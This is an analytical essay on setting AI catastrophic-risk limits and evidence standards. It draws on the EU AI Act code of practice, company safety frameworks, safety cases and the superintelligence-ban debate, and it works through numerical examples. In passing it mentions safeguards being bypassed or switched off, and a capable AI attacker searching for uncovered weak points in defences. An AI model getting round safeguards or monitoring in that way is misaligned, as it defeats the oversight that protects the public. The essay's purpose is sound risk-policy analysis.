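An AI company that copies a risk limit from another industry and adds its own margin could also unknowingly repeat an adjustment that the original regulator had made. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. They report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels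 in Switzerland. A stricter limit may already include disaster aversion, an allowance for poor estimates, or both.

A fresh cost-benefit analysis would avoid this, and Koessler and colleagues think AI may need one anyway, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. The analysis would be very hard to do, but a company would at least know which factors its own limit included.

The proposal also sets a standard of evidence that does not depend on the death toll. The more heavily a decision relies on a risk threshold, the more reliable the risk estimate should be. A company that treats the estimate as one consideration among several can use a rougher figure than a company that approves or refuses a model on the estimate alone.

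### The European Union's safety margin

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code has to decide whether each "systemic risk" from its model is acceptable. (These are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.)

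The company first divides each risk into tiers, which it must define by what the model can do. It may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. It then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before it proceeds.

The measure sets no probability limit, so each company decides whether its criteria become stricter as the possible harm grows. The AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires in general terms that measures to manage systemic risks be proportionate to the risks and consider both their severity and their probability.

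The European Commission's text is more specific about the margin, which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". It must also take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- **The sources of the risk.** For example, the model's capabilities might improve after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers might fail to draw out everything the model can do, or similar assessments might have been inaccurate in the past.
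- **The safeguards.** Someone might get round them or switch them off.

This can be read as counting severity only once. A company's tests for help with biological weapons may be less reliable than its tests for hacking, and an "appropriate" margin would be one fitted to each risk instead of the same one everywhere. The three listed uncertainties all concern how well the company knows the risk, not how many people could die. A recital on precaution likewise emphasises risks for which scientific data are missing or poor, without mentioning the deadliest ones.

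But the text joins the two requirements with "and", which suggests that an appropriate margin has to do more than allow for uncertainty. Other recitals refer to the AI Act's definition of risk, which includes severity, and say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company could conclude that it needs a larger margin for a model that might kill a million people than for one that might kill 1,000, even if its estimates for both are equally good.

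The first reading fits the wording better. Measure 4.1 mostly uses "systemic risk" for a kind of danger the company has identified, and the company applies its criteria to each kind separately. Even if the phrase meant an amount of risk, it would not support a margin that grows with the death toll alone. Two hazards at their limits on a slope −1 line have the same expected deaths, so a margin proportionate to expected deaths would be the same for both.

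Still, the text doesn't exclude the second reading. Whether a company that adopts it counts severity twice depends on its tiers:

| | Margin reflects uncertainty only | Margin also grows with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers become stricter as the possible harm grows | Once | Twice |
| Tiers ignore the size of the possible harm | Not at all | Once |

A company could end up in the bottom left corner if it set its tiers for hacking and biological weapons at similar levels of test difficulty without considering how many people each could kill. A margin that grew with severity would then correct that omission. A regulator who looked only at the margin might object to it, even though it was the only place where the company had considered the death toll.

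### How large should the margin be?

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what confidence level it should achieve. A company that worked through the listed uncertainties one by one could easily end up more cautious than it intended.

Suppose a company finds that the true risk could be twice its median estimate because of later improvements to the model, three times because of weak testing, and five times because of failing safeguards. Each figure is the 95th percentile of an independent lognormal error. Multiplying the three figures compounds caution, as it did in the cancer assessments. The resulting margin of 30 gives the company about 99.7% confidence, while a margin of about 8 would be enough for 95%.

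If one underlying mistake would cause all three errors together, 30 is the right margin for 95% confidence. The company therefore can't tell how cautious its margin is without knowing how the uncertainties are related. Suppose it multiplies the factors for risks that could kill a million people, but combines them properly for smaller ones. It would then require 99.7% confidence instead of 95% for the more severe risks, because of how it combined the factors.

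The margin can also count uncertainty twice, whatever the death toll, if the company's mean risk already includes the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards.

The European Commission lets companies express their estimates without probabilities, using either a score such as "moderate" or "critical" or a matrix that combines a likelihood such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high". A company can't divide a rating of "unlikely" by ten, so its margin has to take some other form.

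Suppose a company uses a risk matrix in which a high-impact risk is acceptable if it is "unlikely" but not if it is "possible". As a safety margin, the company also raises the likelihood rating of every high-impact risk by one step. Severity then counts twice, once in the matrix and once in the margin. It would count only once if the company instead raised the rating of every risk for which its evidence was weak, whatever the impact.

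Regulators can find out which of these a company has done. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The report includes details of the safety margins and has to describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. If the company attributes its margin to weak tests, better tests should allow a smaller margin. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce could ask companies to state how much of each margin comes from uncertainty and how much from the size of the harm.

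### Company frameworks

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, covers the 2025 versions of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies revise these documents, so the details may have changed since.

The review finds that companies use their capability thresholds in different ways. Some companies stop development or withhold release when a model reaches a threshold, as in Meta's framework. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, require particular safety and security standards at each successive level of capability.

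Neither design necessarily includes a limit on probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some frameworks tie their thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but that this mainly captures whether a harm is possible. Koessler and colleagues made the same criticism in 2024, and warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too restrictive. A harm may be unlikely because, for example, criminals have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

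The 2026 review also finds that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires. If a framework has no margin, severity can't count a second time through the margin. But a company can choose a low capability threshold for the same reasons it would add a margin, and outsiders will see only the threshold.

Suppose a test measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a model could help someone cause an event that kills a million people. According to a risk model, a score of 40 means a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, a score of 60 means 1 in 1 million, and a score of 80 means 1 in 100,000. Three companies all set their threshold at 40:

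| Company | Starting limit | Reason for any further reduction | Threshold | How often severity counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1 million | The test could understate the risk tenfold | 40 | Once |
| B | 1 in 10 million, because the company is disaster-averse | None | 40 | Once, but more than in proportion to deaths |
| C | 1 in 1 million | A million deaths calls for extra care | 40 | Twice |

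Each company would publish the same rule against releasing a model that scores 40 or more without further safeguards. If researchers later developed a test that no longer understated the risk, company A should raise its threshold to 60, while B and C would have no reason to change theirs. B and C might never behave differently, but B has stated openly that it gives large disasters extra weight, so other people can dispute that choice.

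A threshold can also be low for reasons unrelated to severity or evidence. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators once set separate risk limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Each old limit looks more than three times as strict as the new one, although the total is about the same. Similarly, an AI company that divides biological risk into several narrow categories needs a lower limit for each.

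### Stronger safeguards for more capable models

As its models become more capable, a company whose framework works like a ladder may also ask for stronger evidence that its safeguards work. This requirement can follow from an ordinary limit on mean risk, even though it looks like a standard of evidence that rises with severity.

Consider two models that could each contribute to an event that kills a million people, for which the limit is 1 in 1 million a year. Without safeguards, the first model carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and the second, which is more capable, a risk of 1 in 10,000. These are the values of q, because the risk returns to these levels if the safeguards turn out to be worthless. The company needs 90% confidence in the first model's safeguards and 99% in the second's. The possible death toll is the same for both models, but the second requires more confidence because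 the event would be more likely if its safeguards failed.

Greater capability might instead raise the possible death toll from one million to ten million and leave q at 1 in 100,000. On a slope −1 line, the limit falls to 1 in 10 million, and the company again needs 99% confidence. In both cases, the higher confidence requirement follows from the limit. The company would count severity twice only if it required more than 99%, such as 99.9%, because the more capable model could kill more people.

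Capability thresholds alone give neither L nor q, so outsiders can't make this calculation for any particular framework. Better risk models could change that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method from Murray and colleagues that divides a scenario into a sequence of events, estimates the risk without AI, uses test results to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combines these estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. A company with such a model could publish its limit, estimate and margin as separate numbers. The review warns, though, that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision and the methods are still at an early stage.

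### Risk compared with what?

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

Suppose a company limits the risk that each new model adds to the one before to 1 in 1 million. If five successive models each add 4 in 10 million, every one passes, but the last carries a total added risk of 2 in 1 million, twice the limit. The review compares this danger to a frog in slowly heating water. A company could apply a severity-based margin to each step and still let the total risk of a catastrophe exceed its limit.

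Koessler and colleagues also usually prefer to measure the increase for a harm that AI makes more likely but didn't create, such as a cyberattack. They point out that if each company treats its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the world without advanced AI, would avoid both problems but would become harder to estimate as AI spread.

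### Confidence in a safety case

Some companies have started to justify their decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites examples from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but these cover only some risks. An explicit standard of evidence is most likely to appear in safety cases, because a decision-maker can ask how much confidence the argument deserves.

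*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence in a safety case's argument to the trust people should place in a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow but has been wrong in one of every 20 such predictions. This confidence is separate from any probability stated in the argument's conclusion.

A developer can therefore make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. The paper says that belief in a system's safety depends on both, but doesn't give a formula for combining them. One way is to calculate the mean risk. Suppose a cyberattack that costs $10 billion would have a yearly probability of 1 in 50 if the safety case were unsound. A developer who is 95% confident that the model poses no risk has a mean risk of 1 in 1,000. A developer who makes the weaker claim that the risk is 1 in 2,000, but is 99% confident in it, has a lower mean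 risk of about 0.7 in 1,000.

The paper also says that the required confidence must rise as systems become more safety-critical. It cites standards for cars and aircraft software that match the amount of safety work to the level of risk, and notes that advanced AI has no equivalent. But its sample safety case concludes that the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and the definition of "unacceptable" can already include severity. The paper suggests defining unacceptable risk as more than some percentage chance of losses, or deaths, above a certain number. If that percentage falls as the losses grow, the safety case for a more dangerous system already has to prove more, even at the same level of confidence.

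Suppose the acceptable probability is 1 in 1,000 for a $10 billion loss and 1 in 10,000 for a $100 billion loss. The paper's rule is right if both losses would be equally likely when the safety case is unsound. If the larger loss would be only a tenth as likely, the limits require the same confidence for both, and requiring more for the larger loss would count the extra $90 billion twice.

### Can anyone reach 95%?

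The paper also tried to calculate confidence for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if AI made a new type of attack possible, the company would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five and taking the system offline within one more. These three steps and the assumptions connecting them made up the argument's seven components.

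With illustrative values that included 60% confidence in prompt detection, multiplying the confidence levels for each component gave about 20% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which subtracts the total doubt about the components from 100%, gave a result below zero, which the paper rounded up to zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component.

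The same multiplication shows how quickly a higher bar becomes impractical. The last column is for a hypothetical safety case ten times as long:

| Confidence required in the whole argument | In each of 7 components | In each of 70 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.986% |
| 99.9% | 99.986% | 99.9986% |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* doubts that experts could justify even 99.3%, because many components depend on predictions about attackers and future technology. It cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one viewed them positively.

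These results assume that every component of the argument has to be true and that the components are independent. The paper notes that the company's monitoring, revision and shutdown might share the same staff and budget, and so tend to succeed or fail together. Several different arguments for the same claim could also raise confidence in it. The table is therefore evidence against long chains of uncertain steps, but it doesn't rule out reaching 99% with a better argument.

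A developer may find q even harder to estimate. The safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what new kinds of attack AI might make possible. If the monitoring might not work, someone has to assess how much harm an undetected attack would do, which according to the paper means assessing a danger nobody has foreseen. That makes it tempting to assume a higher q just because a system could do more damage, which would again count severity twice.

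The paper tried a version of the Delphi method to obtain its probabilities. In this method, a panel of experts makes estimates and then revises them, but the paper used language models instead of human experts. It argues that this makes the estimates reproducible and their reasoning easier to inspect. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, but a regulator could use the repeatability to check for double counting by asking the models the same question about a safeguard twice, with the same evidence but different death tolls. If the estimated chance that the safeguard works changed, severity would have affected the estimate.

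### Reporting ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides too much when experts are mostly ignorant. Lohn gives the example of a die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The person could reasonably put the probability of a star at 1/3, based on the visible sides. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one.

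Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is due to ignorance. An expert on AI could similarly divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

Two experts who both give a 25% probability of catastrophe could mean very different things:

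| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

Lohn wants policymakers to ask for a probability and for the strength of the evidence on each side. The brief sets no limit and no evidentiary bar. A regulator who adopted its terms would have to decide which probability estimate to compare with the limit, and that choice could matter far more than how steeply the limit tightens as harm grows.

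A limit on Belief would favour developers who had studied nothing, because a system with no evidence of danger has a Belief of zero. A limit on Plausibility would be extremely strict. To bring the Plausibility of a million deaths below 1 in 1 million, a developer would need to be 99.9999% certain that the disaster won't happen. A limit on mean risk would require the same certainty if an unsound safety argument made disaster certain. On a slope −1 line, a tenfold increase in deaths would raise the required certainty to 99.99999%, with no separate rule about evidence. A regulator who then required still more certainty because of the death toll would be counting the death toll twice.

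Lohn considers probability "often an inappropriate framing" of AI risk. That is a fair criticism of using it to describe what experts know, because the second expert's 25% rests on almost no evidence. But a regulator who has to approve or refuse a system needs some way to act on the ignorance, and Belief and Plausibility each treat all of it as if it were evidence for one side. Reporting the three parts alongside a probability would show how much depends on the regulator's judgement about how to treat the ignorance.

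Severity could still affect these numbers without anyone noticing. Lohn suggests that analysts can discount the estimates of an expert they consider only partly reliable. If an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one, an analyst who considers the expert 30% reliable would reduce these figures to 6% and 24% and assign the remaining 70% to ignorance.

Suppose a safety team has equally good evidence about two AI systems and is certain that neither will cause a disaster. An analyst rates the team 90% reliable on the system that could kill 100,000 people, but only 30% reliable on the one that could kill a million, because more lives are at stake. The Plausibility of disaster is then 10% for the first system and 70% for the second, and the second system's limit is already ten times lower. The team's past record or a harder technical question would be a good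 reason to trust it less, but the number of people who would die if it were wrong would not.

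## When do the two adjustments together produce an unjustified ban?

When a regulator applies both a strict risk limit and a high standard of evidence, a developer whose system fails the assessment may not know which of the two was the reason. Suppose two new versions of the imaginary AI system that could kill a million people both have a risk limit (L) of 1 in 1 million a year. For both, the safety team claims a risk (p) of 5 in 10 million, half the limit, and admits a 1% chance (x) that its argument is unsound.

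The versions differ in how bad things would be if the argument were unsound. One has no backup, so its risk (q) would be 1 in 1,000 a year. The other has a backup safeguard that would hold the risk to 1 in 100,000. (To keep the comparison simple, the backup makes no difference if the argument is sound.)

Without the backup, the mean risk is

0.99 × 5/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 10.5 in a million a year.

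With the backup, it is

0.99 × 5/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.6 in a million a year.

A regulator who limits mean risk would refuse the first and approve the second. Now suppose the regulator also demands 99.9% confidence that the true risk is within the limit, because so many people could die. Confidence is 99% for both versions, so both fail:

| | No backup | With backup |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk ÷ limit | 10.5 | 0.6 |
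| Confidence that the limit on mean risk requires | 99.95% | 94.7% |
| Verdict under the limit alone | Refuse | Approve |
| Verdict with the 99.9% bar added | Refuse | Refuse |

The added bar makes no difference to the version without a backup. Even if its safety team somehow reached 99.9% confidence and the version cleared the bar, its mean risk would still be 1.5 in a million.

Only the version with a backup is refused because of the evidence bar. At 1% doubt, the bar alone causes the refusal whenever q is between the risk limit and about 1 in 20,000. If q is higher, the system fails the limit anyway.

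Under Talbot Page's rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, the bar for approval depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. The limit implies a yearly benefit worth one life. If the argument for the version with a backup is sound, approval causes half an expected death a year, for a net gain of half a life. If the argument is unsound, approval causes ten expected deaths a year, for a net loss of nine lives. A wrong approval is therefore 18 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which gives a bar of 9/(9 + 0.5), or 94.7%. To justify a bar of 99.9%, the regulator would have to show that a wrong approval is 999 times as bad, about 55 times the ratio these figures support. The million possible deaths can't justify the higher bar, because the net loss of nine lives already includes them.

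### A rule that nobody can meet

Critics of strict AI rules sometimes object that no developer could comply. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this objection in *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast debate about whether to ban AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. He said that nobody can prove a negative. He argued that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for evidence that turbine blades and other parts meet particular standards, not for proof that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent standards for something as general as an AI model.

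The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. In his view, if a company can't make a convincing case that its system is safe enough, the regulator should tell it to "come back when you can".

Tegmark's answer works for the version without a backup. If nobody can get the doubt about its safety argument below 1%, the system can never meet the limit. But the regulator has a good reason to refuse it, because it would cause 10.5 expected deaths a year in return for a benefit worth one life. The developer's inability to provide better evidence is part of that reason.

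On military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West similarly argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety-critical and defence systems must meet established risk thresholds, and that general-purpose AI models are "no exception". They object to AI companies setting their own thresholds when the companies can't meet existing ones. In support, they cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

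But if nobody can get below 1% doubt, the 99.9% bar also keeps out the version with a backup forever, although approving it would save lives on balance. So the fact that nobody can meet a rule doesn't settle whether a refusal is justified. More useful questions are what the regulator would decide under the limit alone, what would be lost by refusing, and whether any evidence someone could realistically obtain would change the decision.

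### What would the regulator decide under the limit alone?

If a system's mean risk is above the limit, its developer can't blame double counting for the refusal. The refusal could still be a mistake, because the limit could be wrong. For example, the regulator may have undervalued the system's benefits. If they were worth 100 lives a year instead of one, the break-even risk would be 1 in 10,000, and even the version without a backup would be worth approving.

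A limit can also be so strict that no system could pass. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, points out that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". The break-even risk would then be zero for any finite benefit. A regulator who accepted this would ban every system with any chance of such a catastrophe, without needing a standard of evidence.

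The paper's solution is the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this principle, a developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. I think the same problem returns here, because if the harm is infinite, every safeguard is worth its cost, so someone still has to put a finite value on preventing the catastrophe. ALARP also needs an upper limit beside it, like HSE's limit for intolerable risks. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for a very dangerous system once there were no practicable safeguards left to add.

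### What does the refusal cost?

Refusing the version with a backup causes a net loss of about 0.4 lives a year, which is the benefit of one life minus 0.6 expected deaths. The loss is small because the limit of 1 in 1 million is already based on a small benefit.

For a real system, the regulator should count only the benefits the system would add beyond those of the best alternative. Tegmark expects that self-driving cars alone will soon save over a million lives a year, and he thinks people can get most of AI's benefits from tools they can control. Suppose a superintelligent system would save 1.2 million lives a year and safer tools would save 1.1 million. Refusing the superintelligent system would then mean 100,000 more deaths a year. A regulator who credited it with all 1.2 million lives would set the limit 12 times too high.

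Ball expects much greater losses from a ban. Ball predicts that by about 2030 AI will have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and greatly accelerated other sciences, without the dangers Tegmark fears. A legal definition of superintelligence might well cover such AI. Ball also worries that letting only one approved group do the research would give it a dangerous monopoly. That harm would also have to be weighed against whatever the ban prevents.

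Sanders and Casar, members of the US Congress, have since proposed such a definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. An opinion article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the losses from a ban would include benefits that people already enjoy, which are easier to measure than Ball's predictions.

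### Could obtainable evidence change the verdict?

If the developer can get the missing evidence, a refusal only delays the system's use until that evidence arrives. If no such evidence exists, the losses from refusal continue for as long as the system would have been useful.

A second argument for safety that doesn't depend on the first can reduce doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend finding one because any argument could contain a mistake. Suppose the developer of the version without a backup finds an independent argument for the same claim, and this argument has a 5% chance of being unsound. The chance that both arguments are unsound is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. This lowers the mean risk to almost exactly 1 in a million, just inside the limit.

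The second argument can be much weaker than the first, but the two have to be independent. If they share an assumption, and the second therefore fails in a fifth of the cases where the first fails, the remaining doubt is 0.2% and the mean risk is 2.5 in a million.

For the version with a backup, an independent argument with a 10% chance of being unsound would meet the 99.9% standard. If the developer could produce one in six months, the refusal would lead to about 0.2 expected deaths. A regulator might accept that loss to keep the rule simple.

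Under some rules, no evidence would help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* suggests that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider has something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of containing an error, and that this chance makes up most of the ceiling on the collider's risk. The ceiling is correct, because the risk can't exceed it even if an error makes disaster certain. But a regulator who compared such a ceiling with the limit would find both versions of the AI system 10,000 times too dangerous. Adding the backup wouldn't lower the ceiling, even though it makes an unsound safety argument a hundred times less dangerous. To comply, a developer would need a safety argument with less than a one in a million chance of error.

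A ban on development can also prevent people from getting the evidence that would justify lifting it. Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If that is right, a regulator who wants to keep the question open could forbid release but allow some supervised research. The people who fear superintelligence most would object that building it is dangerous even if nobody releases it.

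Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary lists no evidence or date that would end the ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and about making AI systems do what their developers intend. But he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

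The permanent ban doesn't count severity twice, because it has no risk limit or standard of evidence. Its supporters would have to argue that any superintelligent system would exceed every reasonable limit, no matter what anyone learned about it.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal sets two conditions for lifting its ban: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, objects that nobody can cleanly meet either condition, so the ban would in effect be permanent. Vague conditions do have this problem, but the licensing process that Tegmark described in the debate is more definite. Companies would quantify the harms and benefits, and independent experts would decide whether the harms were small enough.

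Evidence can also persuade a sceptic to accept more regulation. In 2024, Ball opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because it wasn't obvious that larger models would soon be able to help with biological or cyber attacks. Then OpenAI released o1, which could reason through problems step by step and was much better at science and mathematics than earlier models. Ball concluded that the danger had increased, and supported a narrower Californian law in 2025.

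### When people dispute x and q

All of these answers depend on x and q, and people who study AI disagree about whether anyone can estimate them.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think companies must try. They reviewed the published frameworks of five AI companies and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly scored one company's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and called for a stated maximum risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

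Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect one, or fail to provide adequate safeguards. Any of these failures could make a safety argument unsound, so they all contribute to x. If each had an independent 1% chance, x would be about 3%. The version with a backup would still pass, at about 0.8 in a million, but the version without one would be at 30 times the limit.

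They accept that some of the numbers will be guesses. For instance, a company might estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it hasn't anticipated. They argue that even a rough figure would be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 2% or 0.2% chance. If the estimated total risk exceeds the expected benefits, the company should stop.

That is a limit on mean risk, and it counts severity once. Collman and colleagues also write that an adequate standard for superintelligence would prevent every catastrophic error, "globally and indefinitely". Their position doesn't need a second adjustment for severity, though this standard could look like a demand for certainty on top of the limit. They believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge. If q is that high and everyone could die,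 the bar of 1 − L/q is already close to 100%. People who find their standard too strict should therefore argue with them about q or the benefits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Scientists have some of both for asteroid impacts, but nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, so every estimate of that risk is a personal judgement.

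They also point out that no model can give x, the probability that the model is wrong, or q, the risk if it is.

A forecaster's track record is a poor test of how well they estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and a second who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

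Published estimates differ as widely as this argument would suggest. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. None of them gives a regulator the yearly risk from a particular system.

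A forecaster's number can also be ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an estimate of 10% from inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The regulator should use the 10% like any other mean if it is someone's considered average over everything that might happen. But if it only means "I don't know", putting it into the formula would give a false impression of knowledge.

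Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. They argue that people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers, and that until they can, governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Suppose reviewers of the version with a backup disagree about whether the backup works. If it works, q is 1 in 100,000, and approval gains about 0.4 lives a year. If it doesn't, q is 1 in 1,000, and approval loses about 9.5 lives a year. A regulator who decides by the mean should refuse the system if there is more than about a 4% chance that the backup doesn't work.

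Collman and colleagues would presumably ask the developer to publish an estimate of that chance and to stop if it couldn't defend a figure below 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody can tell 3% from 5%, so neither figure is a sound basis for a ban. They are right that the verdict might depend on a difference too small to measure. But approving the system makes sense only if the chance is below 4%, so the regulator can't avoid the question by doing nothing. A reader who commented on their essay made the related point that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high.

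Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two mistakes differently on the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a strong reason to let people take risks with their own lives, but a weaker reason to let a company put a million other people at risk, since those people could just as reasonably reject the company's belief that its system is safe.

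Unreliable estimates can also be good enough for some decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. For a population of 8 billion, that means about 3 million and 400,000 expected deaths a year. On either estimate, stopping AI would be justified if its benefits were worth less than 400,000 lives a year, and continuing would be justified if they were worth more than 3 million. The disagreement between the groups would affect the decision only if the benefits fell between those two figures.

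This calculation is crude because it treats all of AI as one decision, leaves out future generations, and assumes that the truth lies near the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the lower median could be far too high. But the calculation shows that the size of AI's benefits to people can matter as much as the probability of disaster.

The two sides might agree more easily about reducing q. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for many kinds of defence against AI risks, with society's resilience at the centre and the alignment of AI models as only one part. Ball gave an example in the debate: companies that make genetic material to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Suppose the main danger from the version without a backup is that it could help someone make a virus, and that screening would stop 99 of every 100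 attempts. That version's q would then fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the same as for the version with a backup. Inspectors could test the screening by placing trial orders, without anyone having to forecast extinction.

Collman and colleagues would probably trust the 99% less if the attacker were a capable AI. They warn that covering 99% of the possible weak points may stop only 1% of attacks, because the attacker will look for the weak points left uncovered. Trial orders would therefore be better evidence about ordinary criminals than about a superintelligence.

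### Three rules that count severity once

A regulator can test a draft rule on a pair like the two original AI systems, in which the deadlier one has ten times the death toll but a limit and possible risks ten times lower. A rule that counts severity once, on a slope −1 line, should give the same verdict on both. A rule that asks for more confidence because of the larger death toll can fail this test. At least three kinds of rule pass it:

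- The mean risk, including doubt about the safety argument, must be within the limit.
- The regulator must have a fixed level of confidence, the same for every death toll, that the true risk is within the limit.
- The mean risk must be below the limit by a stated factor, or premium, which the regulator justifies separately.

The table applies each rule to the two versions of the AI system. It also includes a system with a 4% chance that its safety argument is unsound, in which case disaster within the year is certain:

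| Rule | No backup | With backup | 4% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk within the limit | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 95% confidence | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 99.9% confidence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mean risk within the limit, with a premium of 1.5 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Mean risk within the limit, with a premium of 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The limit on mean risk gives the same verdicts as weighing expected deaths against benefits. But it depends on disputed values of x and q, and a developer will be tempted to assume a low q. A regulator could respond by setting q equal to what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, unless the developer has evidence for a backup that would still work. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without making it heavier for deadlier systems.

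A rule with fixed confidence needs less information because it doesn't depend on how far the true risk might exceed the limit. For the same reason, the two versions of the AI system either both pass or both fail at any confidence level the regulator chooses, even though one has nearly 18 times the mean risk of the other.

The rule can also approve a very dangerous system. If a system has a 4% chance of causing disaster, the regulator can be 96% confident that its risk is within the limit, so it meets a 95% confidence requirement. Yet its expected death toll is 40,000 a year, 40,000 times the limit.

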